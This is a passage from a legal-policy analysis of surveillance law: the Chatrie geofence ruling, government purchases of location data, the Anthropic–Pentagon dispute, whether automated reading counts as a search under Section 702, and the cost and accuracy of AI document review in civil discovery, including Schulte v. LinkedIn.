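Four justices joined Kagan's opinion that it was a search, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed for a different reason. The Supreme Court found that everything it had relied on in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly here. Location History was more precise than cell-tower records and could even show which floor of a building a phone was on. Its users treated it as a personal journal, looking up where they had eaten or walked. The police could also use it to reconstruct anyone's movements in any place after the event, "with no real effort". Kagan contrasted this with *Jones* and quoted Alito's opinion in that case against his position in this one.

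The majority refused to make protection depend on how much data the police had obtained. A few hours can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and an officer who opens a front door and sees only the rug has still searched the house. Kagan's main argument was that when the police can pick any two hours from a record of someone's whole life, a small selection is convenient for them but does little to protect the person. A time limit would also be easy to get round. If requests for up to six hours were exempt, an officer might be able to ask for the morning and then, after a half-hour gap, for the afternoon.

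Matthew Tokson, a legal scholar who welcomes the decision, thinks this part goes too far. In Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision*, he agrees that duration should not matter when police can search the past, but thinks it should matter when they fix a camera to a utility pole outside a house. A court that never considers duration can't distinguish a single photograph from the pavement, which is plainly lawful, from months of continuous filming, which may not be.

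The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. The majority answered that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt into something, and that Google had pressed users to turn on the service without making clear how much it would record.

#### The other opinions

Gorsuch would abandon the reasonable-expectation-of-privacy test. He asked why following Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should invade his privacy if an officer could tail him for the same time without a warrant. He argued instead that the location record belonged to Chatrie, who could edit, export or delete it, so it was one of the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects by name. On this view, protection does not depend on how much work the surveillance takes, and a diary would be equally protected however long it took to read.

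Alito, joined in part by Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett, wrote the main dissent. He would have applied the third-party doctrine, because Chatrie had given Google his data voluntarily and the search was short and centred on a public place. He also asked why location data should have protection when bank records, which can show a person's religion, politics and medical visits, have none. Barrett wrote separately that she accepted *Carpenter* but did not think it covered public movements that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed.

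#### What the lower court must decide

The Supreme Court sent the question of whether the warrant was good enough back to the federal appeals court, which must decide whether each of the three steps had probable cause and a specific enough description. If exactly one of the 19 phones belonged to the robber, the chance that a given phone was his was about 5% before the police compared any movements. It would be 11% among nine phones and 33% among three, if the police kept his phone each time they narrowed the list. Whether 5% is enough depends on which probability the judge is estimating. The government says it only had to show that Google probably held information that would help solve the crime.

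Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would already have held that the second and third steps failed. The warrant gave no criteria for narrowing the list. The police had first asked for further data and account details on all 19 users and settled for fewer only because Google insisted.

Chatrie also argues that Google had to search all 500 million accounts to find the 19, which he likens to opening every safe-deposit box in a bank. That argument depends on whether a computer's scan of an account counts as searching it. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes that accepting the argument would also rule out warrants to identify people who searched the web for a particular poison. Chatrie may gain nothing even if he wins, because courts can admit evidence that officers gathered in reasonable reliance on a warrant. Carpenter lost on similar grounds after winning in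 the Supreme Court.

### Why cheapness is a reason but not the test

The Court reasoned that following people was expensive, so the police seldom did it for long, and people could therefore reasonably expect to go about unrecorded. The Fourth Amendment protects that expectation. The legal question is whether the expectation was reasonable, and the past expense of following people is evidence that it was.

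Obtaining Location History would still have been a search if Google had charged the police $10,000 for each request. Police can get bank records cheaply, yet the third-party doctrine still lets them do so without a warrant. In his dissent, Alito overstated the role of convenience when he complained that all that now matters is whether police can get location information easily with technology that an earlier age lacked. The majority also relied on the precision of the data, its reach into private homes and the users' sense that it was their own. Alito is more convincing when he says that nobody can tell from the opinion whether someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches are protected.

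A pure cost test would also have had trouble with this case. Bankston and Soltani's ratio needs an earlier price for the same tracking, and there was none because no number of agents could have tailed an unknown man after he had left. A test based on what people expect today would have a different problem, because people would lose their protection from tracking once everyone knew it was cheap and common. The majority answered that new technology should not change what people had reasonably thought they could keep from the government.

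Warrants restore only part of the restraint that expense once placed on police searches. As searches get cheaper, they become worth making on weaker grounds. Probable cause counters this by requiring the same minimum chance of success however cheap the search is. But probable cause doesn't limit the number of searches, which can still grow quickly if warrants are easy to apply for. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

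A design change by Google stopped these searches more completely than the ruling did. In July 2025 the company moved Location History from its own servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. The Supreme Court ruled eleven months later, seven years after the robbery. A drawback of Kerr's advice to wait for technology to settle is that the technology may be gone by the time the courts rule. Google's change is less selective than a warrant requirement, because it blocks police who have excellent grounds for a search along with those who have none.

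### Location data that the government buys

*Chatrie* concerned data that the police had forced a company to hand over. Government agencies can also buy location data like any other customer, and Just Security notes that the decision gives no guidance on such purchases.

ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), a filing by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes how phone apps and websites record what people do, and how brokers combine those records into profiles and sell them. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search that data. US military customers also bought data from X-Mode, which collected it through other firms' apps, including a weather app,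 a Muslim prayer app and a dating app. Other buyers of Americans' data include the FBI, the Internal Revenue Service and the immigration authorities.

Purchased location trails often come without names. The ACLU and CDT argue that AI can attach names to them faster than any person could, then add browsing records and social media posts. They say AI would do in moments what would once have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months, but they offer no measurements. Experiments by Lermen and colleagues make the claim plausible, although the researchers identified people from their writing, not their location. The brief also cites a court ruling that a few points of location history are almost always enough to identify someone.

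Kerr would leave these purchases outside the Fourth Amendment for now, partly because few court cases involve them. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* argues that cases are few because agencies work hard to keep the purchases out of court documents, and some sellers' contracts forbid agencies to mention the data in legal proceedings. If so, the small number of cases is poor evidence that the practice is rare, and waiting for more cases would favour the agencies that are best at hiding their purchases.

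### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026 this gap became the subject of a contract dispute. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The contract prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th.

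Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work but not mass domestic surveillance. If such surveillance was legal, he argued, that was only because the law had "not yet caught up" with AI. For example, he wrote, the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble these scattered, individually harmless facts into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

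The Department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. According to Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, its central point is that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. The Department's side also has a democratic argument, since voters can remove the politicians who write surveillance law but not a company's executives. Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions and that it may choose its contractors.

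The two sides could agree that the Department would obey the law without resolving their dispute. Buying location data is lawful, so a promise to stay within the law permits the use that Anthropic wanted to exclude. Anthropic's clause was an explicit safeguard, but it covered only Anthropic's product, and the Department could still buy AI from suppliers with no such clause.

In March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the Department had "ample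 support" for its view that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

That case was about whether the Department could exclude a supplier, so it did not settle what data the government may buy. The ACLU and CDT wrote in March 2026 that no federal statute stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. The House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024 to close this gap, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

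## Whether a machine's reading counts as a search

Chatrie's argument that Google searched every account it held depends on whether software can search anything by itself. Suppose a government runs a program that reads every private message in a country of 50 million people. The program alerts officials only when someone appears to be planning a mass poisoning, and it deletes everything else within seconds. In its first year it reports 90 people. The government may have searched nobody, or only those 90 when officials opened the reports about them, or all 50 million when the program read their messages.

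People had little reason to ask whether a machine's reading counts as a search when humans had to do the reading. Now the answer determines whether inspecting every private message requires any legal justification.

### Only people can invade privacy

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in 2005 that machines cannot invade privacy by themselves. Matthew Tokson developed the argument more fully in 2011. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* (2026), a student note in the Texas Law Review, quotes his view that privacy violations expose us to "an observer capable of judging us and imposing social sanctions". Software doesn't judge people or gossip about them, so on this view people lose no privacy when only software reads their messages.

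On this view, the government in the example has searched 90 people, each when an official opened the report. This fits how people treat spam filters, which read every email without making anyone feel searched. But it assumes that no one is harmed until a person learns something. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises some American spying on foreign communications, doubted that assumption in 2023. Its example was an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list, and so stops them from boarding a plane, without any human involvement.

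### Systems that can act

The no-fly example suggests that people lose privacy as soon as a system processes their information, if that system can act on it. Schneier has long defended a version of this view. He argues that undressing in front of a dog is harmless because the dog can't tell anyone, but a computer can pass on what it records, and the people it watches can't check what it keeps. By this test, the government searched all 50 million people when the program read their messages, because the program could have reported any of them and officials could change its instructions from "poisoning" to "tax fraud" overnight.

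It is hard to say which actions should make a machine's reading a search. A spam filter also acts on what it reads, and someone can miss out on a job because it hid an interview invitation. If every consequence counts, nearly all software that handles messages is searching them. If only official penalties count, a critic can reply that the penalty is what does the wrong, and that the law should regulate penalties such as no-fly lists instead of the machine's reading.

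### Drug dogs

In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court reasoned that a trained dog's sniff of a traveller's luggage was not a search, because it disclosed only whether the bag held illegal drugs. *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied the same reasoning to a car that police had stopped for speeding. Nobody has a legitimate expectation of keeping contraband secret, so an inspection that can reveal only contraband does not invade anything the Fourth Amendment protects. If the same reasoning applies to evidence of a planned poisoning, the government in the example did not search anyone, even the 90.

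In a 1984 dissent, Justice William Brennan imagined a device that could detect cocaine on anyone at whom the police pointed it, or inside any building. He warned that, under the majority's reasoning, officers could cruise through a residential neighbourhood and check every home. The Court has since held, in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), that police conduct a search when they bring a dog onto a homeowner's porch. That decision relied on the physical intrusion, so it offers little protection to messages on a server.

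The reasoning also works only if the inspection is accurate. Suppose 50 people in the example were planning poisonings and the program caught 40 of them. If it also wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million, it reported 50 innocent people, so more than half of its 90 reports were wrong. Officials who opened the 50 mistaken reports read private messages that revealed no crime.

### Filtered dragnets

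The law professor Jane Bambauer (2024), in *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, works out what a mass search would have to look like to escape most privacy objections. A filtered dragnet, in her sense, meets three conditions:

- it starts from a crime and looks for the person responsible, instead of starting from a person and looking for a crime;
- it tells the police nothing until there is a high probability, at least probable cause, that the person committed the crime;
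- it withholds details that are unlikely to matter to the investigation, even when they concern the suspect.

Drug dogs don't meet the condition about irrelevant details, because after an alert officers may go through the whole car and see everything in it. Apple's abandoned plan to detect images of child sexual abuse came closer to meeting it. Apple's software would have converted each photo being uploaded to iCloud into a code and compared it with the codes of known images. According to Bambauer, Apple's staff would have learned of a user's account only after ten matches.

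Bambauer expects such searches to expose fewer innocent people than ordinary detective work does. She points out that before investigators in the *Chatrie* case turned to location data, they had looked into a woman's ex-boyfriend because of a false tip, and into someone who owned the same kind of car as the robber. She concedes that most current techniques don't meet her conditions. She mainly fears that those that do will detect too much crime, in a country with too many offences and too much official discretion.

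High confidence is hard to achieve when the crime is rare. If the poisoning program catches 40 plotters, it must make less than one false report in the whole country for 99% of its reports to be right. Apple could hope for a very low error rate because it was looking for copies of known images. A program that looks for a plan nobody has described before has no known examples to check against.

### A reader that can answer questions

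A language model used in place of the program could summarise everyone's messages, infer things the senders never stated and keep an index for officials to query later.

Bambauer remarks that if a police dog could talk, it could reveal what is in a person's bag, how healthy they are and whom they have recently met. A language model can describe what it reads, so the drug-dog cases don't cover it. An engineer could restrict the model's output to a yes or no about poisoning. But one new sentence of instructions is enough to make the model look for something else, whereas a dog trained to find cocaine would have to be retrained.

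Some questions to the model could still meet the conditions for a filtered dragnet. "Who bought this poison and also wrote about this reservoir?" could qualify because it starts from a crime. "What has this senator been doing lately?" would not, since it starts from a person. A summary of someone's year fails the conditions whatever question prompted it, because most of the summary is irrelevant to any crime.

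The human-eyes view dates the search to the moment an official reads the answer, but it understates how much has been searched. Suppose an official asks a model which of a ministry's 1,000 employees are probably looking for another job, and the model names 12. The official has read no messages but has learned something about all 1,000 people, since the absence of a name is also informative. If the model is wrong about one of the 12, that person's career may suffer even though nobody has seen a true private fact about them.

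The power-to-act view handles the wrongly named employee better, but it makes whether reading counts as a search depend on the model's permissions. A model reading an archive would be searching it if the model could open an investigation, but not if it could only sort files. A government that lawfully stored messages years ago would start searching them on the day it connected them to a model that could open investigations. The view identifies when the risk to the people who wrote the messages rises, though it sounds odd as law.

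### Section 702, step by step

American intelligence agencies face these questions under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The section let the government compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. Messages from Americans who write to those foreigners are collected too. Section 702 expired in June 2026, but the surveillance continues under earlier court approvals. The government had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, and the National Security Agency (NSA) refuses to estimate how many Americans' communications it has collected.

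The surveillance court doesn't approve the targets. It reviews the agencies' procedures once a year, and these govern three steps:

1. **Targeting.** An NSA analyst must reasonably believe that the target is a foreigner outside the United States and a likely source of foreign intelligence. If the analyst can't confirm whether someone abroad is an American, the procedures presume that they are not. The NSA must stop if it later learns otherwise.
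2. **Minimization.** These rules limit keeping, using and sharing information about protected people, here mainly American citizens and permanent residents. Agencies delete irrelevant information about them, usually discard unreviewed material after five years and replace names in reports with labels such as "USP1".
3. **Querying.** Before searching the raw messages, an analyst needs a foreign-intelligence purpose, terms that are not too broad and a recorded justification based on facts. FBI agents searching for an American also need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval.

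The querying rules assume that an analyst chooses a search term. The statute defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve the contents of communications or data about them. That definition was hard to apply even to a simple menu in an FBI tool, which let users pick a case file or facility from a list and then review the communications of people in contact with foreign targets. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the Justice Department found that these selections ran queries of the raw data, and that the FBI switched the tool off. The Brennan Center, a legal-policy institute that campaigns for tighter rules, says the FBI had neither counted nor tracked queries made with the tool.

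FBI queries about Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, according to official figures in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Staff of the government's privacy oversight board infer that new rules are deterring unnecessary queries. They may well be right, though uncounted menu selections make the trend harder to interpret.

A language model is much harder to fit under the definition, because it can match a question to messages by meaning. In a Just Security article on AI and foreign surveillance, Patel gives the example of an analyst who asks who is organising a protest. The model can name someone whose messages never contain the word "protest". The analyst typed nothing that identifies that person, so a rule that requires a justification before an analyst types an American's name would not apply.

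### Why the court allowed automatic sorting

The surveillance court has already approved some automated reading. In 2023 the NSA rewrote its procedures so that "processing" would not count as querying. Processing covers machine-initiated actions "designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" raw messages. An action does not count as processing if it shows the information to a person or puts it to investigative use without a person seeing it.

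The court accepted this because it considered retrieving or using information to be the intrusion, not preparing it for retrieval. An algorithm that retrieves Americans' messages must follow the same querying rules as a human analyst. In 2024 the court approved a CIA system that processes messages as they arrive but returns nothing until an analyst submits a proper query.

Neither agency has published how its system works. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* suggests that the CIA's resembles a modern search engine, in which a language model converts every document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The engine converts each question in the same way and returns the documents whose numbers are closest. If the CIA's system works this way, software has read every message before anyone asks a question.

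The note turns the court's reasoning into a general threshold called human observability. An automated system deserves closer legal scrutiny if it makes protected information observable to people. Information that stays inside the system is inert. "Observable" covers anything people can perceive or interact with, so a no-fly listing counts even if nobody has read the messages behind it. This fixes the main weakness of the human-eyes view. Kerr also ties searches to human observation, but he leaves AI-based queries out of his analysis because it is hard to see how a model reached its result. The note argues that courts need only examine what enters and leaves the system.

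The note then predicts that AI will be limited to sorting messages that only human analysts can query. A query needs a factual justification in advance, and the note argues that current models could not supply one without first looking at the protected data. This is the weakest step in the argument, because an AI agent with an investigator's case file and no access to the database could draft a justification from the file much as an analyst does. The note allows for that exception, but if agents can meet the requirement, nothing else in the argument keeps a human in charge of the queries.

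### Where Patel disagrees

Patel argues that language models weaken minimization even where agencies follow the written rules. An agency may keep an American's messages beyond five years if a senior official certifies that they serve an authorized intelligence need. A model can write such justifications far faster than any official can weigh them, so the five-year limit may still apply but lead to few deletions. Models can also undo masking. An analyst who wants the name behind "USP1" must file a request, and the agency logs its decision. A model may work out the name by comparing several reports, without leaving any such record.

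The disagreement with *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* is narrower than it appears. A protest organiser's name on an analyst's screen is observable, so it too would meet the note's threshold for scrutiny. But the threshold only identifies what deserves scrutiny, and somebody still has to write the rule that provides it. The querying rules cover raw messages, so they may not apply to a model that identifies "USP1" from finished reports without using the raw messages.

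The two positions conflict over what happens before anyone looks. Labeling an email as potentially valuable shows it to nobody, so by the note's reasoning it is harmless sorting. For Patel, labeling may be the decisive act, because it keeps the email past the date when the agency would have deleted it. Patel's position is stronger here, because once a label has saved messages from deletion, officials can question a model about them for years. Human observability gives a reasonable date for each search, but it doesn't account for how much stored material officials can search.

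Patel's evidence, by contrast, concerns what models could do. Any decisions the court has made since then about AI in the program remain classified. In Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*, a group of former officials urged Congress to ask whether the court has received a full description of the AI systems in use.

The note's solution also covers only Section 702. Agencies collect much more under Executive Order 12333, which governs spying abroad and involves no court. The NSA once used the order to record virtually every mobile call in the Bahamas, and it kept the recordings for 30 days. Patel notes that the FBI has no specific rules for querying data collected under the order for information about Americans, so a threshold that relies on such rules would have little effect there.

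### Does a query need a warrant?

A human query might be a search even if a machine's sorting is not. Agron Hasbajrami's case raised the issue of querying. Federal agents arrested him in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. In 2014 the government disclosed that part of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. A federal appeals court largely upheld the collection in 2019, but it treated querying as a separate Fourth Amendment event and sent that issue back to the trial court.

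Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled in January 2025 that the queries about Hasbajrami had required a warrant. According to *District Court Judge Rules FISA 702 Queries Required Warrant* (Marquis, 2025), she reasoned that if lawful collection made every later query lawful, the government could build a huge store of Americans' communications and search it whenever it wanted. Courts allow warrantless surveillance for foreign intelligence when waiting for a warrant would hinder agents in collecting urgent information. But messages already in a government database will not disappear, as messages in transit may, and the judge saw no other urgency in the record.

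She also rejected the argument that minimization made a warrant unnecessary. Prosecutors sometimes use a separate team to filter out a suspect's privileged letters, but that team's review doesn't entitle investigators to read them. By the same logic, an automated system's reading of a message would not entitle an analyst to see it.

The ruling didn't help Hasbajrami. The judge admitted the evidence because the agents had reasonably relied on procedures that the surveillance court had approved. Her decision binds no other court, and the appeals court heard arguments in the case again on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026).

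#### The government's case

The government argues that it needs no second permission to look at what it already lawfully holds. A critic of the ruling, writing in Lawfare, notes that no other court has required a warrant for these queries. The surveillance court has repeatedly found them reasonable. In 2024 it reasoned that the targeting rules limit the database to people in contact with foreign-intelligence targets, that minimization removes much irrelevant material, and that each query needs a proper purpose. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* agrees and adds that the database holds only part of a person's life, unlike a seized phone, which may contain all of it.

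Flexibility is also useful in practice, because analysts often run a query to find out whether a tip deserves attention, when they may not yet have probable cause to show a judge. The privacy board's staff found 98.5% compliance with the latest FBI rules but worried that agents had become reluctant to run even proper queries.

The court's reasoning depends on the FBI's compliance, which used to be much worse. The surveillance court once called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread". They included searches for people arrested at protests and checks on political donors. Language models also weaken the argument that the database holds only a small part of anyone's life, since they can infer a good deal from partial information. Lermen and colleagues, for example, used them to identify people from forum posts alone.

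### Expiry and the renewal fight

Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives failed to pass a short extension of Section 702 on 11 June 2026. The authority expired the next day, but collection continued because the court had renewed its yearly approval in March. That approval runs until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

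On 17 March 2026 the court also issued an opinion that the government has kept secret. Senator Ron Wyden (2026), who has read it, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, but gave the details only in a classified letter. The American Prospect (2026), citing a New York Times report on official talking points, says the opinion requires agencies to re-engineer their filter tools to comply with the querying rules. The government had 180 days to publish the opinion and missed the deadline in September. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, criticized the government for still withholding it in late October. Congress is debating renewal while the public can't see how the court treats some of the tools that most resemble AI search.

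Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and supporters of the program want it renewed before the new Congress meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants a vote this year because he expects "a very different 702" to emerge from the next Congress. Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms, and 27 advocacy groups have asked congressional leaders to keep it out of the defence bill. As of 20 November, Congress had not settled the matter.

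Wyden and many of these groups most want a warrant requirement for queries about Americans. That would answer Judge Hall's objection, but Congress would still have to decide whether a question to a language model counts as a query about everyone whose messages the model draws on. Restore the Fourth (2026), a civil-liberties group, warned in March that such tools could make the argument over warrants for individual queries look outdated.

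## Limits on discovery in civil lawsuits

Private parties can also force others to open their files, without a warrant or probable cause. In an American civil lawsuit, each side may demand documents, messages and data from the other before trial, in a process called discovery. The side that receives a demand collects its files, picks out the "responsive" ones (those that match the demand), withholds anything privileged and hands over the rest, usually at its own expense.

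Police who follow a suspect pay their own officers, so expense restrains them. A litigant who demands ten years of emails spends almost nothing on the demand and may even welcome the other side's expense, since a defendant may settle a weak claim to avoid a million-dollar search. Expense limits discovery mainly because the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let the producing side object to the expense. This protection is written down, like an explicit safeguard, but like a latent constraint, it weakens if review gets cheaper, even without any amendment to the rules.

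### Limits that depend on effort

Rule 26(b)(1) allows discovery of unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges weigh six factors:

- the importance of the issues at stake;
- the amount of money in dispute;
- each side's access to the relevant information;
- each side's resources;
- how much the discovery matters to resolving the issues;
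- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit.

Rule 26(b)(2)(B) covers electronic sources that are hard to reach, such as old backup tapes. A party does not have to produce data from a source that it identifies as "not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost", but a judge can order production for good cause. Some of these sources will become easier to use because AI can make sense of a disordered archive, though it can't restore a damaged tape.

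Other rules set numerical limits. Unless the judge or the other side agrees to more, each side may take up to ten depositions, normally of no more than seven hours each, and may ask each opponent up to 25 written questions. AI mainly weakens the case for the limit on written questions, because software can draft the answers from a company's records.

Cheap document review may increase the demand for depositions, because the documents identify people to question. In an antitrust case against LinkedIn, the plaintiffs asked to question 27 witnesses and cited documents that they said linked each one to the dispute. The judge allowed 15 (Berman, 2026, *Ten depositions are too few for this case*). She agreed that the case was too complex for only ten depositions, but held that a witness's appearance in the documents did not by itself justify a deposition.

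### What it costs to read a document

Review has long been the largest expense in producing documents for a lawsuit. In *Where the Money Goes* (2012), Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied 57 large productions of electronic documents by eight big companies. Review accounted for about 73 cents of every dollar spent, processing for 19 and collection for 8.

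Lawyers were already starting to use software to sort relevant documents from irrelevant ones, a practice called technology-assisted review. In 2012, federal judge Andrew Peck wrote the first opinion approving it. Older programs learn from documents that lawyers have already sorted. Newer tools such as Relativity aiR give a language model a written description of what counts as responsive. For each document, the model returns a recommendation, the reasons for it and citations.

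ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* reports prices from 53 people in the business. The most common answer was $0.50 to $1.00 a document for human review and $0.26 to $0.50 for AI review, though about a fifth of respondents reported AI prices of $0.10 or less. Respondents gave their impressions of the market rather than invoiced prices, and more than a third gave no AI price. The law firm Finnegan describes a price war that began in October 2025, when Relativity decided to include unlimited AI review. However, Relativity's documentation describes a limited allowance with charges beyond it, and the company would not disclose the size of the allowance or the extra charges to the researchers Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman.

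Accuracy is also disputed. In *Results Are In*, Keeling describes a test by the law firm Redgrave on about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A 24-person team using older software took 1,123 hours and found 64% of the responsive documents, as estimated from a random sample that an expert read. The AI tool Relativity aiR took 18 hours of attorney time and found 88%, but only 29% of the documents it flagged were responsive, compared with 39% for the team.

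Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found the two methods comparable. The team's 64% for the older software counted only documents that human reviewers had also accepted, but nobody had filtered the AI's choices. With the same human filter on both, the older software reached 64% and aiR 59.5%. Without the filter, the older software reached 97.2%, but only by selecting about three-quarters of the collection. People also disagreed about which documents were responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of those the human reviewers had accepted.

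A program that Cormack and Grossman designed about ten years ago roughly matched aiR after learning from 2,000 documents that the reviewers had sorted. It ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware, after less than an hour of preparation. Cormack and Grossman have a stake in that result, and it comes from a single case, but it suggests that cheap sorting was available well before generative AI and that lawyers kept paying people to read documents.

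### A million documents at five cents each

Suppose a company has to search a million documents, totaling 200 gigabytes, of which 7% are responsive. Human review costs $1 a document and AI review $0.05, near the bottom of the range in the survey. If the AI has the same recall and precision as aiR had in the Redgrave test, it flags about 212,000 documents. Someone must check those for privileged material before the company hands them over.

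| Cost | People read everything | AI reads, people check its flags | AI reads and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting from 40 laptops and phones, at $350 each | $14,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Processing, at $50 per gigabyte | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Hosting for a year, at $10 per gigabyte a month | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Reading a million documents | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
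| Checking flagged documents | included | $212,000 | $11,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,048,000** | **$310,000** | **$109,000** |

The price of reading falls by 95%, but the total cost falls by only 70% if people still check for privilege. If the AI also checks for privilege, the total cost falls by 90%. Collecting, processing and hosting then make up 44% of the remaining cost, up from 5% of the original.

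In a dispute over $2 million, a judge would probably refuse to order the million-dollar search but might well order the $109,000 one. The lower price directly changes only how burden and expense weigh against benefit. It also makes the parties' resources matter less, because a smaller company can afford the cheaper search. It doesn't change the importance of the issues, the amount in dispute, which side holds the files, or how useful the documents are for resolving the case. The burden has fallen less than the expense, because an employee who has to hand over a phone gives up as much privacy as before.

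### Schulte v. LinkedIn

A federal court in California considered much the same question in the summer of 2026, in the LinkedIn antitrust case. LinkedIn Premium subscribers had sued in 2022, alleging that the company monopolised professional social networking and overcharged them. LinkedIn had to search the files of 19 people, known as "custodians". On 15 May 2026 it disclosed 25 keyword searches it would run on those files, and said it would then use Relativity aiR to sort the results, which came to 204,444 documents. When the plaintiffs asked for more detail, LinkedIn said that aiR would make the final decisions on which documents were responsive and that people would check samples from each category.

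The plaintiffs asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler for three things:

1. a ban on filtering by keyword before aiR read the documents;
2. an order to run aiR on the complete files of all 19 custodians;
3. disclosure of how well aiR was working, including its error rate, the number of people checking it and its estimated "elusion", the share of discarded documents that are in fact responsive.

Her order, entered on 1 July, refused all three. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes it at length. The plaintiffs had argued that using keywords "artificially reduce[s]" the set of documents aiR would review, but they had not shown that any of the 25 searches was too narrow. Beeler noted that other courts had already accepted keyword filtering before software review as reasonable and proportionate, according to *Court Evaluates Generative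 AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026). She told the parties to discuss the searches within 21 days and let the plaintiffs return to court if they could not agree.

On the request to search everything, Beeler found that two custodians' files came to about 800 gigabytes and that all 19 would come to several terabytes, with "significant costs related to processing, hosting, and human review". Cheaper AI review does little to reduce the processing and hosting costs. If all 19 custodians averaged 400 gigabytes, as those two did, the total would be 7,600 gigabytes. At the prices in the table, LinkedIn would pay $380,000 for processing and $912,000 for a year's hosting, not counting aiR's review. A customer of that size would surely negotiate a discount, but processing and hosting would be a burden even if review were free.

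Beeler denied the request for the performance figures because it was "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched. Courts generally allow that only when the requesting side identifies a specific deficiency in what it received, and the plaintiffs cited only the number of documents. The parties' earlier agreement on electronic files required them to disclose any use of technology-assisted review. Beeler treated aiR as a form of it and found that LinkedIn had disclosed enough.

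ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* observes that only the producing side has the data to measure elusion, so this refusal means the plaintiffs must find a gap in the production before they can see the figures that would reveal one. The producing side may not know about the gap either. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* points out that the human team in the Redgrave test ran a standard quality check that indicated the team had found 100% of the responsive documents, when it had found 64%.

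Parties can agree to share more. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes an agreement in *James v. Cerebras*, which another judge in the same district approved on 7 July. It covers the AI's prompts and validation results and caps elusion, the share of discarded documents that are actually responsive, at 3%. But when most documents are irrelevant, a review can miss many of the responsive ones and still have low elusion. On the Redgrave figures, the human team missed 26 of the 73 responsive documents in the expert's sample, yet its elusion was just under 3% because it had discarded about 880 documents.

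#### What the order settles about cheap review

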